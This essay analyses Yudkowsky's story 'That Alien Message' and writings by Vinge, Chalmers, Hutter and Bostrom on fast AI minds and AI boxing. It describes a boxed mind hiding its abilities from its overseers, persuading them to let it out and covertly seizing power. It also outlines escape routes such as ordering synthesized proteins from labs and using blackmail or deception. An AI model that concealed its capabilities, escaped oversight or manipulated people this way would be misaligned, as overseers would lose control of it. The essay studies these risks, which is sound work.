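# How "That Alien Message" conveys AI speed by making humans the fast minds

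## What happens in "That Alien Message", and who stands for whom?

"That Alien Message" is a short story with an essay in the middle, by the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A civilization of very bright humans receives a video from outside its universe, one frame every ten years, and gradually works out who is sending it. The humans stand for an artificial intelligence, and the senders, who are slow and rather dim, stand for the people who built it.

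Yudkowsky posted *That Alien Message* on 22 May 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small non-profit he had helped found, which studied how to build an AI whose goals would be good for people. In late 2008, he and Hanson debated the future of AI. Scott Alexander, who discovered this circle of writers that year, recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that thousands of blog readers followed the debate. A later book with contributions by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala collects it. Yudkowsky had posted the story about six months before the debate and wrote it for a different purpose.

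Yudkowsky had begun a long series of posts on quantum physics in April. By May it had turned to how much a scientist can know before experiments force everyone to agree, with Einstein as the main example. In *Einstein's Speed*, posted the day before the story, he argued that Einstein reached general relativity with almost no experimental data, by studying the character of known physical laws and asking what further law would fit with them. He then imagined an alternate Earth whose physicists found the same equations only after decades of patching up older theories. People there, he wrote, would insist that "not even a perfect Bayesian superintelligence" could have got the answer from the orbit of Mercury alone. (A Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability and revises the probabilities by a fixed rule as data arrive.) The story reads as a reply to those imagined people.

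A follow-up, *My Childhood Role Model*, came the next day, and in the later book edition *That Alien Message* still appears between that follow-up and the post before it. The series also includes other short stories. An animated film version, *That Alien Message—The Animation*, was released in September 2024. Arthur Frost heavily adapted the text, and Yudkowsky reviewed the adaptation.

### Keeping an AI in a box

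The story's second half depends on an idea called boxing. In the 2000s, people who worried about powerful AI often suggested running any AI that might be unsafe on a sealed computer and letting it communicate only through a narrow channel, such as a text screen. The overseers, who built and watched this boxed mind, could then read its answers without giving it any means of acting on the world.

Yudkowsky's objection was that the channel ends at a person, and people can be persuaded. He had tested this in role-play, acting as the AI while someone else played the jailer, and had talked his way out. He kept his method secret, so outsiders could not judge how much the result proved. One reader of the story proposed stronger defences for 2050, including encrypted lines monitored for signs of AI, surveillance of supercomputers, and jamming equipment across the whole Earth. The reply was that no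 such defence is safe against something that can out-think its designers.

### The plot

The story is set on an Earth much like ours, except that gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on our scale. One person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and schools teach calculus in sixth grade.

One night, some of the stars suddenly grow brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, one star at a time, about a second apart. This regular timing is visible only from Earth, so whoever is responsible has timed the light from stars all over the galaxy to arrive here in order. The stars' positions show no pattern, but the sequence of brightenings and dimmings can be read as a string of bits, and nearly everyone takes it for a binary message. A few careful thinkers object that this assumes too much about the cause.

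The analysts find structure quickly. The bits fall into groups of 32, and each group differs only slightly from the one before, by 7 bits the first time and 9 the next. This repetition shows that the message was not written to save space. After about five hours, at bit 16,385, the sequence roughly starts to repeat, so it must be laid out in rows of 512 groups. It looks like a picture with four colours to each point. But neighbouring points are more alike along rows than down columns, which should not happen in an ordinary flat picture. The stars stop after a month and a half, and 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256).

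Then nothing comes for ten years. The physicists and cryptographers keep working on the single grid they have, and two theories survive. In one, the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another, flattened onto a surface. In the other, the grid encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that all change in step according to a simple rule. To guard against theories that only fit the data they were built from, teachers occasionally show the first 32 rows to gifted students who have never seen the sequence, and test whether the students' models predict the other 224. Both theories pass in the sense that new students keep arriving at them, and nobody finds a better one.

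When the flickering resumes, the first 128 bits, about two minutes' worth, are enough to rule out the automaton theories. The second grid shows the same five-dimensional scene with some of the objects slightly moved. So the grids are frames of a video, and the humans will get one frame every ten years. Physicists write equations for the motion. The third frame contains information about acceleration, which forces a large correction to the equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as the theory predicts.

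Here Yudkowsky breaks off, asks "My moral?", and argues in his own voice for a page or so. Then the story resumes, millennia later.

By this time the humans can see that some of the objects are creatures that use their tentacles to move other objects and make signs. The creatures are trying to teach the humans the word "rock". The humans conclude that the senders have badly underestimated them and are not very bright, and that the best alien scientists may be about as able as human undergraduates. They also become fairly sure that their own universe is a simulation running on an alien computer. They decide not to probe it for bugs, in case they shut themselves down, and begin to plan how to persuade the aliens to let them out, which will require them to seem stupid.

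The aliens take another million years to explain how to signal back. By then most of humanity is in frozen storage, and a crew of nine cloned geniuses looks after the Earth. Its members are replaced generation after generation until a hundred million people have served. When the conversation starts, the humans keep hiding what they can do and quietly acquire power in the world outside. This last part takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything.

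### Who stands for whom

In "That Alien Message", humans play the AI, and slow aliens play its human makers. We can call this exchange of roles the inversion.

| In the story | In the debate about AI |
|---|---|
| The humans | The AI, a boxed mind |
| The aliens | The AI's developers and overseers |
| The simulated universe | The computer that runs the AI |
| The flickering stars | The input channel, for example a webcam |
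| One grid | One frame of video |
| The lesson about "rock" | The developers' first attempts to teach the AI |
| The means of signalling back | The output channel |

Yudkowsky never states this in the story, and up to the pause it can be read as a first-contact story. It reminded two commenters of *His Master's Voice*, Stanisław Lem's novel about scientists who try to decode a signal from the stars. A newcomer to the blog asked in the comments whether the point was that the Earth people were collectively the AI. Another reader replied "Close" and said the point was that they are only "a fraction as smart/quick as a Bayesian proto-AI", where "proto-AI" means an early, unfinished AI.

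On that reading, the humans understate what an AI could do. Yudkowsky's essay in the middle of the story supports this, saying that nothing he has shown the humans doing comes near the theoretical limit of what the data could reveal. The humans are flesh and blood, they age, and each generation has to learn physics from the beginning. If even they can do this to the aliens, the argument goes, a machine could do it more easily. This is also why the hardware melts whenever anyone in the story's world tries to build a powerful AI. Yudkowsky admits in an aside that he put this in only so that there would still be ordinary people around after seventy years. Otherwise the humans would soon have handed the work to machines, and the reader would have lost the familiar minds to identify with.

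Yudkowsky explained in *My Childhood Role Model* why he used humans. If he had described a superintelligence in a box, looking at a webcam, he thought readers would have asked how it could know what to make of a two-dimensional picture. They would have pictured "a ghost in a box" that knows only what someone has told it, and would not have applied their own ingenuity to the grid of bits. Readers do apply it when the story gives the puzzle to a planet of human scientists, because they know what cryptographers and physicists do with a puzzle. But human scientists start with a world's worth of science already behind them, and commenters raised that objection almost at once.

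### The stated moral

The moral Yudkowsky draws midway through the story is that Einstein did not come "within a million light-years" of using his sensory data efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its favourite hypothesis, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might even guess the theory from a single frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. Many readers have doubted these very strong claims.

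He is responding to a remark he says he sometimes heard, that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees that there is. One additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses with a combined probability *p* predict that the next star will brighten, and all the others predict it will dim. With probability *p* the star brightens, which eliminates the other hypotheses and their share of 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p* it dims, which eliminates the share *p*. The expected loss is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of one half when *p* is one half. A surprising bit can eliminate more than half, but the average stays below that limit. If *p* is nine tenths and the star dims, nine tenths of the probability is eliminated, but this happens only one time in ten, and the average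 loss is 18 percent.

Yudkowsky adds that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

Yudkowsky complains that people hear the word "limit" and imagine something modest. He points out that a supernova's power output is also limited, but he would not advise facing one in a flame-retardant suit. Each ideal bit halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits reduce a million to about one. The 128 bits that rule out the automaton theories could in principle single out one possibility from a number with 39 digits, and for the whole first grid the number would have more than a million digits. The grid is highly redundant, so the true figure is much smaller, but the limit is still far beyond what human scientists ever reach.

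Yudkowsky's theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, an imaginary procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives the simpler ones more weight, and updates all of them on every bit that arrives. No real computer could carry it out, but he uses it as a standard of comparison, and his civilization of Einsteins still does badly against it.

### Speed, in the last lines

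Yudkowsky names quick thinking as a subject in its own right only in the closing lines. He writes that the aliens were not very smart, "even before taking into account their slower rate of time". Their thinkers kept repeating that there is a bound to what one can extract from sensory data. The humans "were smarter than them, and thought faster", and the aliens failed to see what followed from that.

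Yudkowsky's other writing from around the time of the story in 2008 mostly supports the reading that it is about evidence. The "speed" in the title *Einstein's Speed* refers to getting to the truth on little data, not to how quickly a brain runs. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he says his subject had been the efficient use of evidence. His guide to the series, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, posted that June, summarizes the story as a lesson about what a large team could deduce from one or two frames of a picture, and leaves out the aliens, the box and the difference in pace.

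Yet time comes up repeatedly in the story and the discussion around it. Yudkowsky claims that our own civilization would think of general relativity if it had ten years to analyze each frame. In the follow-up, he describes the story's cast as thousands of Einsteins "thinking for decades". He also defends the idea that a single machine could match them, calculating that if an important insight takes five minutes, a month of sixteen-hour days has room for 5,760 of them. The reader who answered the newcomer combined intelligence and speed as "smart/quick". In December 2008, during the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky linked back to the story from a post called *Hard Takeoff*, where he suspected that a medium-sized computer cluster could think "at a serial speed much faster than human", serial meaning one step after another.

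The theoretical limit is the most that the data could reveal. How much of that a mind learns depends on its methods and on how long it can work before the next frame arrives. Yudkowsky gave his humans both better minds and ten years per frame, and never separated the two advantages, so the story could be about inference, speed, or both.

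## What did arguments about thinking speed already say?

Before "That Alien Message", people had already argued, without a story, that a machine could think much faster than a person. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Neurons are slow. The fastest fire about 1,000 times per second, and nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 150 metres per second.
2. Electronic parts are fast. Transistors switch billions of times per second, and signals can pass between processors at close to the speed of light.
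3. Electronic parts could do the work of neurons without needing so many extra steps that their advantage disappears.
4. So a mind like a human one could run on electronic parts and do years of thinking in moments.

The figures for neurons come from Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead compares a neuron's peak rate of 200 firings per second with a processor's two billion cycles per second, a ten-million-fold gap. But these rates describe individual components rather than thought, and how much of the gap would remain in a working mind depends on the third premise.

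Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allowed for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They assumed that doing the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, and still concluded that human-quality thinking could run 10,000 times faster. A billion switches per second, divided by 1,000 operations per spike and by 100 spikes per second, gives 10,000. In an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they describe a simpler circuit that only tracks which neurons are firing and uses fixed rules to work out which will fire next. It would run at full transistor speed, but it probably couldn't do what a brain does, because real spikes rise and fall at different rates and a circuit with fixed rules can't learn. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration. If a spike needed ten million operations, each waiting for the one before, the same calculation would give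 no speed advantage.

The speed ratio is the amount of time that passes for the fast mind while one unit passes for the slow one. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at a ratio of one million, the fast mind does a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of the slow mind's time.

| Speed ratio | A year of thought takes | A thousand years of thought take | One day outside gives the fast mind |
|---|---|---|---|
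| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 37 days | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours | 2,700 years |
| 10,000,000 | 3 seconds | 53 minutes | 27,000 years |

Yudkowsky's chapter gives 31 seconds and eight and a half hours for the middle row, both rounded down a little.

### Why a crowd can't replace a fast mind

A thousand people working for a year put in as many hours as one person working for a thousand years, but they may not get as far. Some work is parallel, so many people can do parts of it at the same time, such as searching the boxes in an archive. Adding people can't shorten serial thinking, because each step needs the result of the one before.

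Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the effects of faster computing, gives an example of a calculation that can be split among processors and one that can't. A single processor needs 1,023 additions in a row to add up 1,024 numbers. A large group of processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total in ten rounds. But nobody can split up the calculation of how three stars move under each other's gravity this way, because each set of positions depends on the one before. The longest chain of steps that must happen in order is called the critical path, and no number of processors can finish the job in less time than that chain takes.

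This is the reason for Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If workers can share out a fraction *p* of a job, and there are *N* of them, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If *p* is 0.9, nine tenths of the job can be done in parallel. Ten workers then finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times as fast. As *N* grows, *p*/*N* shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches but never exceeds 1/0.1, which is ten.

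If a research problem of this kind would take one person a thousand years, a thousand people would need a hundred years for the serial part and just under one more for the rest. A single mind with a speed ratio of 1,000 would finish everything in one year, because it would also do the serial steps a thousand times faster. Nobody knows what *p* is for a problem like finding general relativity, so the example shows how the advantage works but not how large it is.

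A fast mind also loses less time to communication than a group does. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 guide for an online group reading Bostrom's book, concludes from this that a comparable fast mind should do at least as well as a group at anything. It considers one exception, that a group can bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but suggests that a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. A sped-up copy of one person would have to learn them all first, though, and might bring the same blind spots to each.

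Readers of the guide disagreed about how much adding more people has helped science. One estimated that the number of scientists had grown at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000 while the number of significant advances had hardly changed, and blamed the limited attention scientists can give to each other's work. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replied that the easy experiments had run out and each new one was harder than the last. A fast mind wouldn't be held up by colleagues with no time to read its papers, but if the remaining problems are harder, they are harder for it too.

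### Vinge's locked home

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the speed argument to boxing fifteen years before Yudkowsky's story. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked at home with only limited data access to their "masters" outside. If the masters thought a million times more slowly than you, he writes, there is little doubt that you could find a way to escape over some years of your own time.

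In these two sentences, Vinge already reverses the roles by making the reader the boxed mind and the overseers slow. At his ratio, ten years of planning would take a little over five minutes of the overseers' time, but he doesn't give that figure or describe the plan.

Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speed, which he illustrated by imagining a dog's mind sped up enormously. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give it any human insight, and clearly expected the answer to be no. He thought the strong kind was a better guide to the future and complained that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to be based on the weak kind. His reply to Drexler, though, needed only the weak kind. If a prisoner no cleverer than we are could escape by having more time, a cleverer one looks even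 harder to confine.

He also thought that a weakly superhuman mind would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At a ratio of one million, three weeks outside is about 57,000 years for the mind. Later in the essay, he says that a mind that never grows in capacity would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which is only a day or so outside at the same ratio. By the second estimate the prisoner would become repetitive much sooner, but even a day is plenty of time for a plan that takes five minutes.

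Vinge noted that a human-level artificial mind built on hardware weaker than a brain would be "literally slow". He thought this unlikely, because the software would probably take so long to work out that much more powerful hardware would be available by then.

### Yudkowsky's box

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* came out in the same year as the story, in a collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, but an earlier draft is dated 31 August 2006. In the published version, he credits Vinge with the idea of the sped-up mind but misremembers the term as "weak superintelligence".

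He argues that a brain a million times faster than ours is physically possible, even without making it smaller or colder. This doesn't show how fast the first AI would be. He then considers the objection that a fast mind is no great threat because it can affect the world only as quickly as its hands can move, or as quickly as it can order human hands to move.

In reply, Yudkowsky asks the reader to suppose "that a human civilization were locked in a box" and could affect the outside world only through the very slow movement of alien tentacles, or of mechanical arms that moved at microns per second. That speed is about right for a millionfold difference in thinking speed, since a hand moving at one metre per second would seem to the people in the box to move at one micron per second. He says they would put all their creativity into finding the quickest way to get faster arms.

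He sketches one such path. The fast mind works out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make the molecules. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get somebody to mix the vials that arrive by courier. He says some of those laboratories boasted of a 72-hour turnaround. He doesn't convert that figure, but at a ratio of one million it is more than 8,000 years of thinking time. The fast mind would spend nearly all of its time waiting, so it would badly want a faster way to act on the physical world, and it could prepare each step thoroughly.

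Yudkowsky offers this as one imaginable path and says he doesn't know the shortest one "because I do not have eons to ponder". That is fair, since his whole argument is that having eons makes a difference. But it also means the boxed humans drop out of the chapter almost as soon as he introduces them. The chapter and the story both have boxed humans, aliens and tentacles, though the chapter shows nothing of the aliens except their tentacles.

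The chapter also uses the first nuclear reactor to make a point about speed. Physicists took years to get the reactor built, but once Enrico Fermi let the reaction run in December 1942, its intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky warns that confusing the speed of AI research with the speed of a real AI is like confusing the speed of physics research with the speed of nuclear reactions. Overseers used to the pace of AI research could be badly unprepared for the speed of a real AI.

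### Speed and intelligence come apart

The philosopher David Chalmers brought these ideas into academic philosophy two years after the story, in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, from a speed explosion, in which they design ever faster ones. He traces the second idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once human-level machines do that work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite limit if physics didn't interfere, though Chalmers accepts that it would.

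Chalmers then supposes that each new machine is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last. After ten rounds, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent, if it makes sense to put intelligence on such a scale. He stipulates that an increase in speed alone doesn't count as an increase in intelligence.

Chalmers also defends something close to the third premise. He argues that the brain is a machine and that we will eventually be able to emulate it, by simulating its internal workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulated brain would be an artificial intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computer could reproduce human thought, while John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers sets aside Searle's and Block's objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour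 alone, which is also what the overseers of a boxed mind have to worry about. But a successful emulation could still be slow, so this argument supports only part of the premise.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a reply to Chalmers, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) looks at a speed-up from both sides. He imagines a society of software minds, the "insiders", who live in a virtual world and are watched by ordinary humans, the "outsiders". If the virtual world and everyone in it speed up together, the insiders notice a difference only if they can see our world, where everything seems to slow down. Hutter writes that the outsiders "would appear slower (but not dumber)" to the insiders.

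The outsiders can record what happens inside and play it back in slow motion, but they fall further behind as they watch. If the inside runs 1,000 times faster, they would need six weeks to watch one hour of it at a natural pace. Eventually their equipment can no longer record the details, and Hutter thinks the virtual society would then look like a physical process, something like a black hole seen from a safe distance. He doubts that anyone outside would still connect it with intelligence.

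Hutter then considers a single mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It has more time to think about each observation, which should lead to better decisions, but it gets fewer observations per hour of thinking. He suggests there may be a limit to how much it can learn from so little information, however long it thinks, but he leaves open how far away that limit is. This is almost the remark that Yudkowsky set out to answer in the middle of "That Alien Message". The story's stated moral bears on speed because a thousand years between two observations helps little if a week is enough to learn everything the first one can reveal, but helps a great deal if the data hold far more than a week's work could extract, as Yudkowsky claims.

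### Bostrom's teacup

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the fast mind the name most people now use, "speed superintelligence". He defines it as a system with all the abilities of a human intellect that works "much faster", meaning faster by several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is an emulated brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. These figures are about right. At the 10,000 ratio, ten hours of reading would take under four seconds, and a five-hour afternoon would contain almost six years of work.

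He then describes how the world would look to such a mind. Your friend drops a teacup while your mind is running 10,000 times faster than usual. You watch the cup sink towards the carpet over several hours, while your friend's posture slowly becomes a "frozen oops", and you have time to order another cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. The blogger Milan (2024) reproduced this passage without comment in *On the potential of superfast minds*, along with the lines about the book and the thesis.

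The scene's arithmetic is loose. A cup that falls one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like about an hour and a quarter at this ratio. Your friend would have to drop the cup from nearly six metres up for the fall to last three hours. You also might not see much of it because, as Sandberg points out, the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor, which receives less light in each sampling interval. An eye that sampled 10,000 times more often would get one ten-thousandth of the light each time.

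*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on LessWrong, the site that grew out of Overcoming Bias, makes a similar comparison. It compares watching a person walk to work, for a mind running a million times faster than a human's, with watching grass grow. The walker would cover about twelve centimetres in a day of that mind's time, which is faster than most grass grows, but the comparison still conveys how slow the person would seem.

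Bostrom also imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology but a million times our population. If at least one person in every ten billion has the ability of Newton or Einstein, he reckons, 700,000 such people would be alive there. Multiplying either the number of people or their speed by a million gives a million times as many hours of thought, but the two changes help with different problems. Bostrom expects speed to help most with long chains of steps that have to happen in order, and numbers to help most with work that people can divide up or that needs many different perspectives. He suspects that a third kind, quality superintelligence, which thinks better and not merely faster or in greater numbers, would be the most capable.

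### What the reader still had to imagine

Vinge took the fast mind's point of view when arguing about speed in 1993, as did Yudkowsky in the chapter published the same year as "That Alien Message" and Bostrom in 2014. Chalmers, Hutter and Bostrom all wrote after the story, so Yudkowsky can't have drawn on their texts for it, but those texts show how careful authors handled the subject without a plot.

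Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom say very little about what a fast mind would do with its time. Vinge gives his prisoner years to think but covers them in a single sentence, without describing the thinking. Yudkowsky's boxed civilization has eons, and he declines to guess how it would use them. Bostrom's observer has several hours to fill and spends part of them asleep. None of them shows why the extra time matters by having a fast mind get further with a problem or learn more about the slow world between one event and the next.

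These arguments also left readers to imagine the slow people. Vinge describes his masters only as slow, and Bostrom's friend only drops a cup. Neither scene shows the fast mind saying something and having to decide what to do while it waits for an answer. Hutter says the most about the slow side, but his outsiders can see that something enormous is happening and that they no longer understand it. He doesn't describe overseers who think everything is going well.

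## How does the story make the reader feel the difference in speed?

The earlier arguments gave a fast mind an enormous amount of time but didn't describe what it would do. Yudkowsky fills that time with work. Near the start of *That Alien Message*, he devotes a whole paragraph to the first 96 bits, which take about a minute and a half of flickering. The next discovery takes five hours. The first grid takes a month and a half, and then the physicists have ten years to think about it. By the end of this part of the story, twenty years pass in eight words: "And the Sixth Grid, and the Seventh Grid."

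Yudkowsky gives all these times in human units, so readers can compare them with their own lives. Ten years is long enough for a student to become a professor, or for a physicist to abandon one theory and learn another. A scientist who is thirty when the first grid arrives will be ninety when the seventh does, and will probably retire after seeing only four.

The silences between grids also help the reader feel the difference in speed. At 1.005 seconds per bit, a grid takes about 49 days to arrive, so for nearly 99 percent of each decade the humans receive nothing and can only think. If the same bits had been spread evenly over the ten years, one every 75 seconds, the humans would have had just as much data, but a reader would naturally have credited each advance to the latest bits. In the story, the humans develop the two surviving theories during a silence, so only thinking can have produced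 them.

### From "they" to "we"

For the first half of the story, the narrator shares the reader's position and describes the people of the other Earth from outside. "Everyone thinks" the grid is a picture, and "people reason" that anything this powerful could already have killed them. Even the word "us" separates the reader from those people, who settle on a way of turning bits into numbers that is "not the binary encoding that seems obvious to us".

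The reader's point of view shifts in the essay that interrupts the story. Right after saying that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Yudkowsky writes "We would think of it", meaning our own civilization, which puts readers in the machine's place. When the story resumes, the aliens are "trying to teach us to say 'rock'", and "us" now includes both the reader and the people of the other Earth. After this, "they" usually means the aliens.

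Yudkowsky doesn't always use "we." He uses the third person when "humanity" or the nine clones who look after the Earth decide something. But "we" do nearly everything in the escape, which he tells in the past tense, as if a survivor were looking back.

The switch to "we" comes shortly before the clearest sign of what the story is about. An early hint comes when physicists suspect that the message is "from beyond the Matrix", a reference to the 1999 film about people who live in a simulation without knowing it, but on a first reading this looks like a joke. The story refers directly to the AI debate much later, when the humans plan how to persuade the aliens "to let us out of the box". By then the reader has followed seventy years of patient science and has good reason to want the scientists to survive. The scientists' universe runs on a computer that belongs to clumsy strangers, so hiding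 their intelligence seems prudent. People who worry about whether an AI can be kept in a box fear that it would hide its abilities from its overseers for the same reason.

Psychologists have some evidence that this order of events helps. *Changing beliefs and behavior through experience-taking* reports experiments with stories about a gay or African American character. Readers outside those groups took on the character's identity more, and relied less on stereotypes when judging the character, if the story revealed the character's group late rather than early. These experiments support Yudkowsky's method only loosely, because their stories had individual characters and his has hardly any. Nobody on the other Earth has a name except Einstein, who appears only in passing. His story also reveals that the humans are in an AI's position, not that they belong to another group.

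The evidence on pronouns is weaker. According to *Stories in Action*, a review of research on narrative, a first-person point of view makes an audience feel closer to a character. But in *First- or Third-Person*, Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a novella by Arthur Schnitzler, as a book or an audiobook, either in the original third person or with "he" changed to "I". The pronoun made no difference to empathy or identification. Neither finding is about a narrator who changes from "they" to "we" halfway through, and "we" can include the reader, unlike "I". Still, following the scientists for seventy years probably does more than the pronoun to make the reader feel close to them.

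### Slow teachers

Yudkowsky's aliens try to talk to the fast minds, unlike Bostrom's friend with the teacup, and the result is comic. Millennia after working out the physics of the aliens' world, the humans are sitting through the lesson on "rock" and calling their teachers "awkward children".

"That Alien Message" puts the humans in a situation most readers know, where somebody slowly and kindly explains something they already understand. At the pace the story implies, a sign that takes an alien two seconds to make would take the humans nearly 4,000 years to watch. The humans can't interrupt, because the aliens don't explain how to reply for another million years.

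Unlike Hutter's insiders, Yudkowsky's humans mistake slowness for stupidity. They reason that the senders have underestimated them and so can't be very bright. This is doubtful, because a few thousand years is only a few seconds for the aliens. Somebody who switches on a new program and holds up a rock a few seconds later hasn't had time to underestimate anyone. The million-year wait is less than nine minutes for the aliens, which is quick for a teacher who has to establish two-way communication from nothing.

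Yudkowsky means the aliens to be dull as well as slow. They give a mind they don't understand access to their Internet after half an hour of conversation, which is better evidence of dullness than the lesson was. But readers see the slowness and the dullness together, and can't easily tell how much of their contempt comes from each.

The aliens' last opinion comes from their "primitive equivalents of rationalists," who repeat the objection about finite data that Yudkowsky answered in the essay. Many of the blog's readers thought of themselves as rationalists. Any who had agreed with the objection halfway through now heard it from the losing side, after following the story through half a billion years in which believing it had done little to protect the aliens.

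This works as persuasion, but it proves nothing, because an author can make any character lose. The aliens' statement is also true, as Yudkowsky had already conceded. The aliens were wrong to judge how much a frame could reveal by how much they would learn from it in the time they spent looking.

### What the numbers imply

Yudkowsky waits until the last few paragraphs to say how long any of this took the aliens. Then he gives the figures quickly: thirty minutes to learn their psychology and get Internet access, five more to work out their network protocols, and "Three of their days, all told". The next sentence converts the total to half a billion years. He doesn't divide one by the other, but the sum is short:

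500,000,000 years × 365.25 days ÷ 3 days ≈ 61 billion

The humans think about 61 billion times faster than the aliens, so one alien second gives them about 1,900 years. Vinge's prisoner, at a ratio of one million, gets less than twelve days for each second outside. Whether any real machine could reach such a ratio is a separate question. The story's figures come from the 2008 text, and *That Alien Message—The Animation* changes some of them.

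| What happens | Time for the humans | Time for the aliens |
|---|---|---|
| One grid arrives | 49 days | 0.07 milliseconds |
| The wait from one grid to the next | 10 years | 5 milliseconds |
| The seven grids | 70 years | 0.04 seconds |
| The aliens explain how to signal back | 1 million years | 8.6 minutes |
| The humans learn alien psychology and get Internet access | 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
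| The humans work out the network protocols | 580,000 years | 5 minutes |
| The humans solve the aliens' version of protein folding | about a century | 0.05 seconds |
| Everything | 500 million years | 3 days |

Yudkowsky gives both figures only for the last row. For each of the other rows, he gives one figure or enough to work it out, and the other follows from the ratio. A reader who doesn't stop to calculate senses a huge gap but doesn't know its size. In the comments on *That Alien Message*, one reader described the machine as running "a hundred trillion times faster than we do", and another spoke of the aliens as thinking a billion times slower. These two figures differ by a factor of 100,000, and the true figure lies between them.

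Some of the story's numbers fit together fairly well. If ten years for the humans is about 5 milliseconds for the aliens, the aliens' camera takes some 190 frames per second, compared with about 30 for a typical webcam. At 30 frames per second, ten years per frame would make the humans 9.5 billion times faster than the aliens. Three alien days would then give the humans 78 million years, about a sixth of Yudkowsky's figure. This is close for two figures that he had no need to match. The aliens may also have a better camera than a typical webcam, and nobody knows how long their days are.

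The crew of nine is harder to reconcile with the story's timeline. Yudkowsky says a hundred million people are born into the crew before the plans can begin. If they all served during the first million years, each would have had about a month in the job. Spread over the whole half billion years, they would serve 45 years each, an ordinary working life, so the number fits the story as a whole but not the point where he puts it.

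The table also shows that most of the time is spent waiting. The "rock" lesson, the persuasion and the network protocols take up about 44 alien minutes, or one percent of the three days. That leaves the humans around 495 million years for reading physics papers "bit by slow bit", sending orders to laboratories, finding an alien to mix the vials, and letting one generation of tiny machines build the next. Yudkowsky gives a length for only one stretch of hard thinking in this period, the century on protein folding. He may have taken the three days from the 72-hour laboratory turnaround in his earlier chapter. The humans sound impatient by the end, when they can "finally begin to do things at a reasonable speed".

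One commenter thought the long wait badly damaged the story's moral about how much data can reveal. At one frame every ten years, the humans receive 100,000 frames in a million years. They understand the physics after three, and apparently learn little more than the word "rock" from all the others. The wait is also awkward for reading the story as being about speed, because thinking faster helps only while there is something left to work out. By the fifth grid the humans are predicting the aliens' world almost perfectly, and another decade of thinking about each frame gains them very little physics. They use some of the time to study the aliens' psychology and make plans, but eventually most of them go into frozen storage because they have nothing to do.

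### Speed without the other advantages

The humans have at least four advantages over the aliens. They think faster, each of them is smarter, there is a whole planet of them, and they can carry out a plan over many generations. Imagining the story without each advantage in turn gives a rough idea of what it contributes.

If the humans lost only their speed, the frames would arrive at 190 per second, like a film. Brilliant people could record them and would probably understand the physics before long. But the aliens would have explained how to signal back within nine minutes, whereas in the story people needed five hours of flickering just to notice that they were looking at rows. During the half-hour conversation that followed, the humans would have to study an alien psychology, agree on a plan and carry it out. No planet could organize itself that fast, however clever its people were. In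 the story, an alien who speaks for five seconds gives them more than 9,000 years to prepare an answer.

Yudkowsky thinks the humans in the story would manage the physics even without their extra intelligence, and he raises their average IQ only to make it certain. His IQ figures are loose. If scores follow the usual bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15 points, one person in a million scores above about 171. If the average rose to 140 with the same spread, about one in 54 would reach that score, far more than the one in a thousand he counts as potential Einsteins. Even at his rate, a population the size of ours in 2008 would include more than six million of them.

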